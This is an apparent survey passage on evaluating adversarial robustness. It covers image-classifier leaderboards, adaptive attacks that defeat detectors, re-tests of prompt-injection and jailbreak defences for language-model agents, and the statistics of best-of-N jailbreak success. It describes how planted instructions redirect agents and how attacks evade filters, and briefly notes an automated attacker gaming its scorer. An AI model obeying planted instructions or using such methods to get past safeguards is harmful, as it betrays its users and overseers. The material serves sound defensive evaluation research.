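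Measuring the true gap also requires a lower bound on robust accuracy, which only a proof can give. For one small CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard, a proof guarantees at least 32.24% robust accuracy, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.64%. AutoAttack therefore missed errors on at most 0.4% of the images for this network, but no such proof exists for the leading models.

The same limit applies to a shortcut that Scionis and colleagues proposed for comparing defences. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, they reject the new one, because more queries can only lower its curve. This saves two-thirds of the queries. It shows that the new defence would rank lower in this test, but a stronger attack might lower the established defence's curve more than the new one's.

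### How the order changes with ε and the norm

When Scionis and colleagues reran AutoAttack at different values of ε, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking under l2, and all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two under l-infinity. Some movement is inevitable, because at very small ε the order mostly follows accuracy on unaltered images, which tends to be lower in robust models. At very large ε, most models have close to zero accuracy, so a few images can decide the order. Models seem to swap places less often above the usual ε, where Scionis and colleagues found only one swap under l-infinity.

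They also proposed a ranking that doesn't require choosing an ε. It divides the area under each defence's curve by the area under a *defence frontier*, the curve obtained by using the most robust defence for each image. Under l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, this ranks one network first even though two others each keep over 1 percentage point more accuracy at ε = 8/255. The ranking still depends on how each ε is weighted. The area gives equal weight to every ε up to the point where the defence frontier reaches zero, but someone choosing a defence only against barely visible changes would want a different weighting.

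Changing the norm can matter far more. The network that ranked first under l-infinity was 16th of 20 under l2 and 14th under l1. At the usual limits, it kept 66.7% accuracy against l-infinity changes but only 7.8% against l1 changes. A network trained against l1 changes kept 35.7% against l-infinity changes and 51.7% against l1 changes. A defence's place on the l-infinity leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy against l1 changes, which can be concentrated in a few pixels.

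An attacker limited by a fixed norm can still choose how to spread the change across an image. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the ℓ1 limit and also capped the change to each pixel value at 32/255 or less. Across 18 tests on ordinary networks, the attacks typically kept 97% of their success by spreading the change more widely. On adversarially trained networks, the loss in success varied much more.

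### When defences fit the test

A fixed test is useful because it applies the same attack to every defence, runs automatically without the defence's designers, and stops them from quietly choosing weak settings. Croce and Hein's first results showed how much this mattered. They recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

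The disadvantage is that designers can run the standard attacks while they work. A designer who tries many versions of a defence and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score may unintentionally select a version that hides errors from AutoAttack's four attacks instead of removing them. RobustBench's organisers describe its adaptive evaluations as a way to prevent such "overadaptation".

On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, only five of the 98 defended models have a best known score more than 0.2 points below their AutoAttack score. Four of those five are in the top 16, and all four either add a component to an adversarially trained network or combine such a network with another. For 11 other models, mostly ordinary networks with adversarial training, the designers ran a further gradient attack, which lowered the score by at most 0.13 points.

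The total of five is only weak reassurance, because most of the 98 have no adaptive evaluation listed. Still, AutoAttack seems to give accurate scores for conventional adversarially trained networks, the kind researchers have most experience attacking. It is least dependable for new mechanisms, where a good score may show only that the mechanism interferes with these four attacks. A lead of a point or two from a new component is therefore not good evidence of robustness until someone has attacked that component directly.

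## Attacks designed for one particular defence

According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the threat model should be the only limit on an adaptive attack, so once a defence is complete, the tester may use anything in its description or code. Many tests of language-model defences allow much less. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), for example, describes a first round of static tests on Google's Gemini 2.0, in which researchers optimised attacks against the undefended model and then replayed them on the defended one. Failing such a test shows that a defence is weak, but Carlini and colleagues called these tests "of very limited utility" because passing shows only that the defence can stop attacks aimed at a different system.

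### Fooling a classifier and its detector together

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and add a *detector*, which rejects images that look tampered with. An attack then succeeds only if the classifier gets the image wrong and the detector accepts it.

Suppose an attacker can change two quantities, u and v, by up to 1 each. The classifier's margin is 1 − 2u, so the classifier makes a mistake when u is above 0.5. The detector rejects the image when u − v is above 0.35. An attack on the classifier alone raises u to 1 and leaves v at 0, so the detector rejects the result.

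An adaptive attack can instead track both the margin and the detector's excess, u − v − 0.35, and lower whichever is larger at each step. It succeeds when both are negative. With steps of 0.3, the search goes as follows:

| Step | u | v | Margin | Detector's excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.35 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.35 |
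| 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.05 |

Step 2 fools the classifier but not the detector. Step 3 gets past the detector, but the classifier is correct again. Step 4 fools both. On a real network, a search can alternate between the first two outcomes without ever reaching the third, which is why much of the tester's work is finding a better objective.

The tester usually reads the defence, finds the part that blocks the search, writes an objective that includes it, and runs the attack. If the attack fails, the tester looks for the cause and revises the objective. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, followed this procedure against a detector based on *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network. The detector ran the network 30 times on each image and rejected the image if the answers varied too much. It caught 75% of adversarial examples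 on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attack ignored the detector.

Carlini and Wagner first tried a method that had worked on other detectors. They merged the classifier and the detector into one network with an extra class, "adversarial", whose score was

(1 + d) × the highest ordinary logit

where d is positive when the detector would reject the image. As long as the highest ordinary logit is positive, the extra class wins exactly when the detector objects. A targeted attack on the merged network therefore has to get past both parts. This had worked every time against a detector made from a second neural network, but the dropout detector still caught 60% of the new adversarial examples.

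They traced the failure to the detector's use of probabilities to measure variation. As in their earlier work, this made the objective hard to balance against the size of the change. They therefore dropped the detector's formula and made several fixed copies of the network, each with different parts switched off. They then searched for a change that made every copy give the same wrong answer, which would leave the detector little variation to measure. The revised attack succeeded 98% of the time.

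If the researchers had stopped after their first attempt, they would have reported that the detector caught 60% of attacks designed for it. The detector did make the attack harder. The average l2 change to MNIST images rose from 2.05 to 3.68, enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the change grew about fivefold but remained invisible.

### Ten detectors, then thirteen defences

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, and none withstood an attacker with full knowledge. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

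One of the ten detectors examined the classifier's inner layers and caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that still ignored the detector, the best version that training produced caught 81% and wrongly rejected 28% of ordinary images. An attack on both the classifier and the detector defeated it completely, with changes that were 34% larger on average but still invisible. Keeping the detector's parameters secret helped little, because an attacker could train a similar detector and attack that instead. With somewhat larger changes, 98% of the resulting images also fooled the original detector.

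Carlini and Wagner urged designers to test each defence against attackers who know about it, and designers gradually did so. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that the share of defences with such an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The paper re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had an adaptive test, and its attacks reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below the claimed figure. The designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

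Some designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without asking what would break theirs. Others had written an objective that could improve without bringing the attack any closer to success. One defence, for example, had a separate detector for each class and chose the class whose detector gave the highest score. Its designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do this by raising every score equally, which would leave the answer unchanged.

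The new attack targeted one wrong class at a time and raised that class's score relative to the others. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, with the defence set to reject 5% of ordinary images. The testers thought a much lower figure was unlikely because the defence was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking. Increasing the attack from 100 steps to 200 and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

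In another case, a detector added noise to each image and checked how much the logits changed. Its designers claimed that it caught 71.4% of attacks. It could detect PGD because PGD made the network unusually confident, and minimum-norm attacks because they left images so close to an error boundary that noise changed the network's answer. The testers instead chose an ordinary picture from another class and altered the image until its logits matched that picture's. The detector then caught at most 17% of attacks. When the testers also averaged over the noise, it caught none.

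### Twelve defences for language models

Adaptive attacks are harder to automate for language models. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues pointed out that text consists of separate units, so an attacker can't adjust it by tiny amounts the way they can adjust pixels. There is also no agreed formula for what counts as a harmful answer. The paper noted that people still found worse failures than automated attacks did.

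Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argued that designers of language-model defences had forgotten the lessons from image classifiers. Most tested their defences on fixed lists of old prompts or ran a generic attack with little computation. In a study that USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, published in 2026, Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences from four families:

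- *Prompting* defences add instructions or mark which text to trust (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO).
- *Training* defences teach the model to resist examples of attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign).
- *Filters* use a separate model to screen text (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor).
- *Secret-knowledge* defences run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about (Data Sentinel and MELON).

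Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker, and for each defence they chose the ones they expected to work rather than trying all four. The first followed gradients. The second was a language model that learned from its scores through reinforcement learning. The third was a search in which a language model varied the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth was a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

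They tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in the emails, messages or other data that an AI agent reads. The search could make up to 800 queries for each of 80 cases. The table compares the search with the benchmark's own fixed attack. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row except MetaSecAlign's, because MetaSecAlign is a specially trained model.

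| Defence | Family | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5% (designers reported 2%) | 96% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
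| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | 58% |

The other four defences did no better on other benchmarks. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and in every case tried against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the same attacker made the protected model do a different task from the one its user had set. The model did that task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

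The fixed attack was too weak to test some of these defences. On GPT-5 Mini with no defence, it succeeded 0% of the time, while the search succeeded 75% of the time. A designer who used the fixed attack on that model could therefore have reported a perfect result for a defence that did nothing.

PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues doubted that PIGuard would keep its advantage against attacks if someone adjusted it to produce an acceptable number of false alarms.

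They also concluded that the prompting defences were no better than no defence. Their figures support this for three of the four models but not clearly for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting reduced the search's success from 75% to 47%. Sampling error on 80 cases would explain a drop of about 15 points, and this one was 28, but the search also varies a lot from run to run and they ran it only once per case.

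#### Scoring and comparison

An automated attacker may learn to exploit the scoring instead of the defence. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score with a trick that revealed no real weakness. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked every attack by hand. In the human contest, the automatic check was sometimes wrong, so human judges ruled on appeals.

Rando and colleagues described the opposite risk, in which an attack that fools the model also fools the language model that judges the answers, so a successful attack counts as a failure. If a defence used the same judge as its filter, it would get a perfect score by definition, because it would block every answer that the judge would have counted against it.

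Nasr and colleagues warned that their attack success rates are not comparable across defences, because the benchmarks and attackers differed. For instance, the 100% rate against Circuit Breakers and the 71% rate against PIGuard come from different tasks with different definitions of success.

The twelve defences are not a representative sample either. Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted data. Planted instructions could not have changed that plan in most of the chosen cases. These systems suit fewer tasks, but because the study left them out, it can't support the claim that every defence against prompt injection fails.

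#### People against the automated search

The contest and the search overlapped on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded on each. But up to about 500 people tried each combination, while the search ran only once, so this gap doesn't show that a typical person is a better attacker than the search.

Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75%, about two more combinations than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search still missed weaknesses that people could find. Nasr and colleagues recommended using both people and search.

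### Re-tests of agent defences and JBShield

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences on 100 cases, using agents built on two small open models. They had full access to the models and defences, and each of their attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time.

The original attacks, which had not been optimised, succeeded only 9% of the time on the agent built on Llama3-8B, even without a defence. The rise to over 50% therefore reflects both optimisation and tailoring the attack to the defence. Detection rates show the effect of tailoring more directly. One detector flagged 61% of the original attacks but only 1% of the adaptive ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

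Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, re-tested a jailbreak detector that rejects a prompt only when two warning signals inside the model are both strong. Its designers had reported a 0% success rate for an adaptive attack but had not described the attack in detail. Derya and Sunar tried three objectives, revising each in light of the one before:

| Objective aimed at | Reported success rate | Successes per 100 prompts |
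|---|---|---|
| The model only | 6.1% | 6 |
| The detector only | 50.0% | 47 |
| Both | 53.4% | 47 |

(The first row shows the main setting, and the second and third show the best setting.) The reported rates leave out prompts for which the search produced no candidate attack. When all 100 prompts are counted, the combined objective did no better than the best attack on the detector alone. The main finding, that the reported 0% was far too low, holds with either objective.

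### What a break proves, and what survival proves

Withstanding an adaptive attack is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* states as an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. In an earlier example, rounding a classifier's inputs stopped PGD completely but made the classifier easier to fool.

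The same caution applies to Derya and Sunar's replacement for JBShield, because JBShield also scored well until someone other than its designers attacked it. Derya and Sunar's own best adaptive attack on the replacement succeeded only 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. This is better evidence than JBShield's designers gave, because Derya and Sunar described their tests in detail.

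Adaptive attacks sometimes fail, and those failures are some evidence that a defence works. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways to keep secrets from an attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. When ordinary program code checked each response before the user saw it, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. Those attacks all came from one automated system, so a different attacker might still succeed. The code also had an easier task than most filters, because it had to protect known secrets rather than recognise harmful text in general.

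#### When the idea may outlast the implementation

A break refutes a particular version of a defence, with particular settings and software. One of the thirteen image defences counted the attack steps needed to change the network's answer, and used this number as evidence of tampering. The testers reduced its accuracy to 0%. They also found that the designers' software had left out a standard step of PGD, which is to take the sign of the gradient, and thought the defence would probably have worked better with it.

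ME-Net, another of the thirteen, randomly deleted pixels and rebuilt the picture before classifying it. When the testers averaged over the random deletions, its accuracy fell from 35% to 15%. They then attacked the classifier alone, without the deletion and rebuilding steps, but couldn't reduce its accuracy below 10%. This was surprising because the classifier had never trained on attacked images. Training on damaged pictures may therefore make a network slightly more robust, although a stronger attack might remove the remaining 10%.

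Adversarial training is the clearest case of a defence that worked after early versions failed. Nasr and colleagues noted that training on weak or precomputed attacks fails against adaptive ones, but that generating strong attacks throughout training gives real robustness to that kind of attack. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and scales poorly to large models.

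Good results on one model may also fail to carry over to another. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested a defence that rewords prompts before the model reads them. It reduced attack success from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B but not on Mistral-7B, where success was 60% with the defence and 50% without it. (The paper called the Mistral figures provisional because it had used simple rules to judge the answers.) A better version of a broken defence might work, but anyone who argues this has to build and test that version.

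### Disputes over skill, standards and resources

#### Dependence on the tester

A weak tester may fail to break a weak defence, and the designers, who usually run the first test, have little incentive to break their own work, so a defence's survival is hard to interpret. A successful attack doesn't have this problem, because anyone can check it by running the adversarial examples through the defence. Nasr and colleagues recommended that designers spend time trying to break their own defence by hand, since they know it best. They also asked designers to release their code and make the defence easy for others to query.

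#### Can a program do it?

Giving every defence its own attack brings back the ranking problem that AutoAttack was meant to solve. One response is to automate part of the adaptation. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that searches for a good combination of reusable parts from existing adaptive attacks for each defence. In tests on 24 defences, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten of them, and was about as strong or stronger on the rest.

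*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* argued that no automated tool could test every defence thoroughly. Its attack on a k-winners network left 0.16% accuracy, while AutoAttack had left 18.50% on a network of the same kind. The newer program narrows such gaps when the known parts can exploit a defence's weakness, but attacking a new kind of defence may require a part that nobody has written yet.

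#### How much the attacker may know and spend

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. They followed a long-standing rule in computer security that a system should stay safe even if the attacker knows how it works. They accepted that some real systems are safe because breaking them would take impossible amounts of computation, but they did not count a defence as safe in this way if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day.

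Some of these attackers had a detector's confidence scores or a full description of the defence, which few real attackers have. The results suggest that these advantages matter less than one might expect. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. Participants in the human contest beat every defence without being told which ones were in use.

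The successful searches also needed few queries. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro tests, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence. These medians exclude searches that failed after 800 queries, so they understate how many queries the harder cases need.

#### Defences that only raise the cost

Rando and colleagues recorded the view that a combination of imperfect measures might be secure enough in practice. Nasr and colleagues themselves thought filters worth using against unsophisticated attackers. To judge such a defence, a tester needs to know how much it raises the attacker's costs. *TRACE* (2026) proposed a simple measure:

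cost per success = average budget spent per target / attack success rate

Dividing this cost with the defence by the cost without it shows how many times more expensive the defence makes each success.

On GPT-5 Mini, for example, Spotlighting roughly tripled the number of queries per success. Without the defence, the search succeeded in 75% of cases, with a median of 58 queries, and failed in the other 25% after 800. If we treat the median as an average, that comes to about 244 queries per case, or 325 per success. With Spotlighting, the search succeeded in 47% of cases, with a median of 73.5 queries, which comes to about 976 per success by the same calculation.

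Having to make a thousand automated queries is a small obstacle for an attacker, unless the service blocks accounts after a few suspicious requests and the attacker can neither practise on a copy of the system nor keep opening new accounts.

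## How attack success on language models grows with the number of attempts

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. An attacker who can ask again needs only one success, just as an attack on an image classifier needs only one restart to find an error. In a jailbreak test, each target is a request that the model should refuse, so ASR@N is the share of requests that get a harmful answer at least once in N attempts. If a tester tries each of 50 requests 100 times and gets exactly one harmful answer to each of 25 requests, ASR@100 is 50%, although only 0.5% of the attempts worked.

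If every attempt at a request has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, at least one of N succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt. Over 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 60%, even though the attack has not improved.

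The attack success rate at one attempt (ASR@1) doesn't determine the rate at 90 attempts (ASR@90), because ASR@1 is an average over requests. Suppose ASR@1 is 1%. If every request has an independent 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, ASR@90 is about 60%. If one request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do, ASR@90 is still 1%.

### The power law

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 159 harmful requests from the public HarmBench set. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, a single attempt with the original wording succeeded on 0.6% of requests. With altered versions, the success rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. A successful version produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time when they sent it again, so many of the successes depended partly on luck.

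Hughes and colleagues found that the results roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b)

where a and b depend on the model and the kind of input. Once most requests have fallen, −log(ASR@N) is almost equal to the share still unbroken. The law then means that every tenfold increase in attempts cuts the unbroken share by the same factor. They fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the final rate, at 7,200 or 10,000 attempts. The average error across text, images and audio was 4.6 percentage points, and the predictions were consistently too low for the models that the attack eventually broke most often.

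A power law is surprising because, if each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed that individual requests behave this way. The power law appears only in the average across requests. Attacks on easy requests succeed early, and after N attempts most of the remaining requests have a chance of success of around 1/N or less per attempt. The average failure rate falls more slowly than exponentially because some harder requests always remain.

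Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). This also explained an exception in the 2024 data, where the success rate on Llama 3 8B had risen faster than any power law. The attack had succeeded on every request within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no long tail of very hard requests to slow the average's rise.

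### A different chance for each request

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a method of prediction. They assumed that each request has its own fixed success probability θ, and that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with a density proportional to

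θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1)

The two parameters, α and β, set its shape. A small α means that many requests have a chance close to zero.

To get ASR@N, multiply this density by (1 − θ)^N, the chance that all N attempts fail, and average over θ. The product has the same form as the original density, with β + N in place of β, so the average has an exact formula:

share still unbroken = [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N) / Γ(α+β+N)]

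Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions (Γ(4), for instance, is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). When N is large, the second bracket is close to N^(−α), which gives

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Take α = 0.4 and β = 4. The average chance at one attempt is α / (α + β) = 0.4 / 4.4, or about 9%. The first bracket is Γ(4.4) / Γ(4) = 10.14 / 6 = 1.69, and 100^(−0.4) is 0.158, so ASR@100 is about 1 − 1.69 × 0.158 = 73%. The exact formula gives 74%. The next table compares these requests with a set in which every request has the same 9.1% chance:

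| Attempts | Chances vary (α = 0.4, β = 4) | Every request has a 9.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | almost exactly 100% |

In the first set, requests that have failed 100 times have on average only a 0.4% chance of succeeding on the next attempt, because the easier requests have already succeeded. In the second set, only luck separates the requests that have failed 100 times from those that have succeeded, so each still has a 9.1% chance.

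The approximate formula is accurate only for large N. In this example, it gives −69% at one attempt, and 33% instead of 41% at ten. Feng and colleagues derived a correction that replaces N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, which here means adding 3.7. With this correction, the formula gives 41% at ten attempts.

#### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

To make a prediction, Feng and colleagues make n attempts at each request, count the successes, and find the α and β that best explain the counts. They then extrapolate from the measured ASR@n:

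ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

If ASR@100 is 73.6% and α is 0.4, then ASR@1,000 should be about 1 − 0.264 × 0.398 = 89.5%.

They tested the method with three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two automated judges, using the same 159 HarmBench requests. Their predictions of ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts per request were off by 1.66 percentage points on average and 6.05 points at worst. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true chance of success, was off by 12.04 points on average. That method is easy to beat because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, but an average error below 2 points is still useful. With only 80 of the requests, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.1 points.

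The attack that succeeds most often with one attempt may not do so with many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random alterations used by Hughes and colleagues had a lower ASR@1 than an attack by a specially trained language model, but they were ahead by 15 attempts. According to one of the judges, the random alterations had succeeded on 92.62% of requests after 1,000 attempts, and the trained attacker on 75.16%. A tester who compared the two at a single attempt would have chosen the less effective attack for anyone able to make many attempts.

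The formula also gives the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate. In the example with α = 0.4, reaching 95% would take about 6,600 attempts. In one real test, Feng and colleagues predicted from 200 attempts that an attack would need 466 to reach 95%, and it needed 484. (One passage of their paper describes a small α as a sign of fast growth, but the formula implies the opposite.)

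### Does the exponent stay fixed?

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that there is no fixed power law, because the exponent keeps rising with more attempts. Biroli tested five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 400 harmful requests and up to 10,000 attempts per request. The exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Making ten times as many attempts cuts the share of requests still unbroken by only a fifth when the exponent is 0.1, but by 99% when it is 2.

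Some of this rise is compatible with the Beta model. In the example above, the exponent climbs from 0.14 at two attempts to 0.39 at 100, because the power law holds only for large N. Under the model, the exponent should then level off at α, but Biroli found no sign of this.

In Biroli's own model, the logarithm of each request's success probability roughly follows a bell curve, so extremely hard requests are rarer than under a Beta distribution. Biroli fitted both models to data from at most 100 attempts on two Qwen language models, then extrapolated to 10,000 attempts. The new model's estimates of the share of requests left unbroken were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model.

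When few requests remain unbroken, these errors have little effect on the ASR. If 1% remain, an error of a factor of two changes the ASR by at most one percentage point. On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Biroli's results therefore don't contradict the small errors that Feng and colleagues reported at 1,000 attempts.

The earlier data also provide some support for a rising exponent. Nine of the twelve predictions by Feng and colleagues were too low, two were too high and one was exact. Some of the 2024 forecasts were also too low. A rising exponent would produce such underestimates, so a power law extrapolated from a small test will probably understate the success rate of an attacker who makes many attempts.

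Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan found in 2026 that the power law eventually gives way to exponential growth in attack success. Biroli attributed this change to the limited number of requests in the test. With 400 requests, the unbroken share is an average of 400 exponential curves. After enough attempts, only the hardest request still contributes much, so the average follows that request's curve.

To check this, Biroli repeated the calculation on random subsets of the requests. The change to exponential behaviour came sooner in smaller subsets, as it should if the size of the dataset causes it. The change is therefore mostly a sign that few hard requests are left in the test.

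Most of Biroli's experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of a request, which requires access to the model itself. A check with altered text showed the same general structure, but Biroli did not test commercial models or study attacks that improve step by step. The main judge was also unreliable. In an audit on one language model, people agreed with only 14% of its harmful verdicts, compared with 79% of a stricter judge's. Biroli's model still extrapolated well with the stricter verdicts, so the shape of the curves is better supported than the absolute rates.

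### What zero successes allow

Suppose 100 attempts at a request all fail. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, and setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that the result allows at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 100 independent attempts at a request all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 failures with no success, that upper limit is about 0.3%. A 3% chance is far from safe if the attacker can keep trying, since another 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 10% chance of success, a tester would need about 28,000 independent failures on the same request, with no successes.

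The same rule works for whole requests. If an attack with 100 attempts each breaks none of 100 requests, it would probably break at most about 3% of similar requests with the same budget. The calculation uses the 100 requests rather than the 10,000 attempts, because attempts at one request give little information about another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit of 3.6% instead of 3% for such a result, because it uses a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5% of the probability above the upper limit.

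The bound also applies only to attempts like the tester's, which were drawn from one attack's distribution of prompts and sent to one version of the model with one set of settings. The test puts no limit on the success of an attacker who chooses prompts differently.

### Attackers that learn from earlier replies

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, shows how large this difference can be. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) wrote 21 scenarios in which an AI agent has a task and a rule to keep, such as not revealing a password. A second language model attacks it, reads the reply, and tries again, up to 15 times. The attacker remembers everything, while the defender starts each attempt in a fresh session. (Jain and colleagues call each attempt a round.)

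They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders, in 945 contests:

| Defender | Success at the first attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth attempt, where Jain and colleagues stopped to save computation. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives 8.3% to 19.0%, which they later revised to the figures above.)

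Some of the increase would have occurred with any repeated attack, so the researchers tested the effect of the attacker's memory separately on three scenarios. The attacker won 13 of 36 contests when it could see its earlier attempts and the replies, and none of 36 when it could not, although it had 15 attempts in both cases. If the contests are treated as independent trials, the true success rate without memory could plausibly be as high as 8%, compared with the 36% observed with memory.

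The attacker also won more often when the defender did not remember earlier attempts. In another test on three scenarios, the attacker won 31 of 54 contests when the defender started afresh each time and 17 of 54 when it kept the conversation. An attacker who can open a new session after every failure therefore has an advantage, which a test within one long conversation may miss.

Models with low overall attack success rates also had serious weaknesses in particular scenarios. In a larger follow-up on the password scenario, attackers beat Claude Opus 4.6 in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3 of 60. In a scenario about accepting a scientific paper, they beat Gemini in 26 of 60 and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Most combinations of attacker, defender and scenario in the main test had only five contests, and zero successes in five are consistent with a true success rate of up to 45%. Jain and colleagues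 warned against reading such zeros as guarantees.

### Attempts that are really one attempt

All the formulas above assume that the attempts differ in some way that could change the outcome. Zhang and colleagues found that an early version of their own experiment broke this assumption. They sent the same prompt 100 times to a model with a fixed random seed and a *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, of zero. Each answer came from a real call to the model, but the 100 answers were copies of one attempt, apart from small differences caused by how the software grouped requests.

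If such a test finds no successes, the result should be counted as zero successes in one attempt, which is consistent with a success probability of up to 95%. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 1 and ran the experiment again. They recommend dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of attempts. In their main tests after this change, that ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low ratio is only a warning, because a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same refusal each time.

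### Judges that make mistakes

Testers usually rely on another language model to judge which answers are harmful, and repeated attempts magnify the judge's errors. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. Over 100 attempts per request, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the tested model never gave a harmful answer. A real 1% chance of success per attempt would produce the same curve, so testers can't tell the two apart from the curve's shape.

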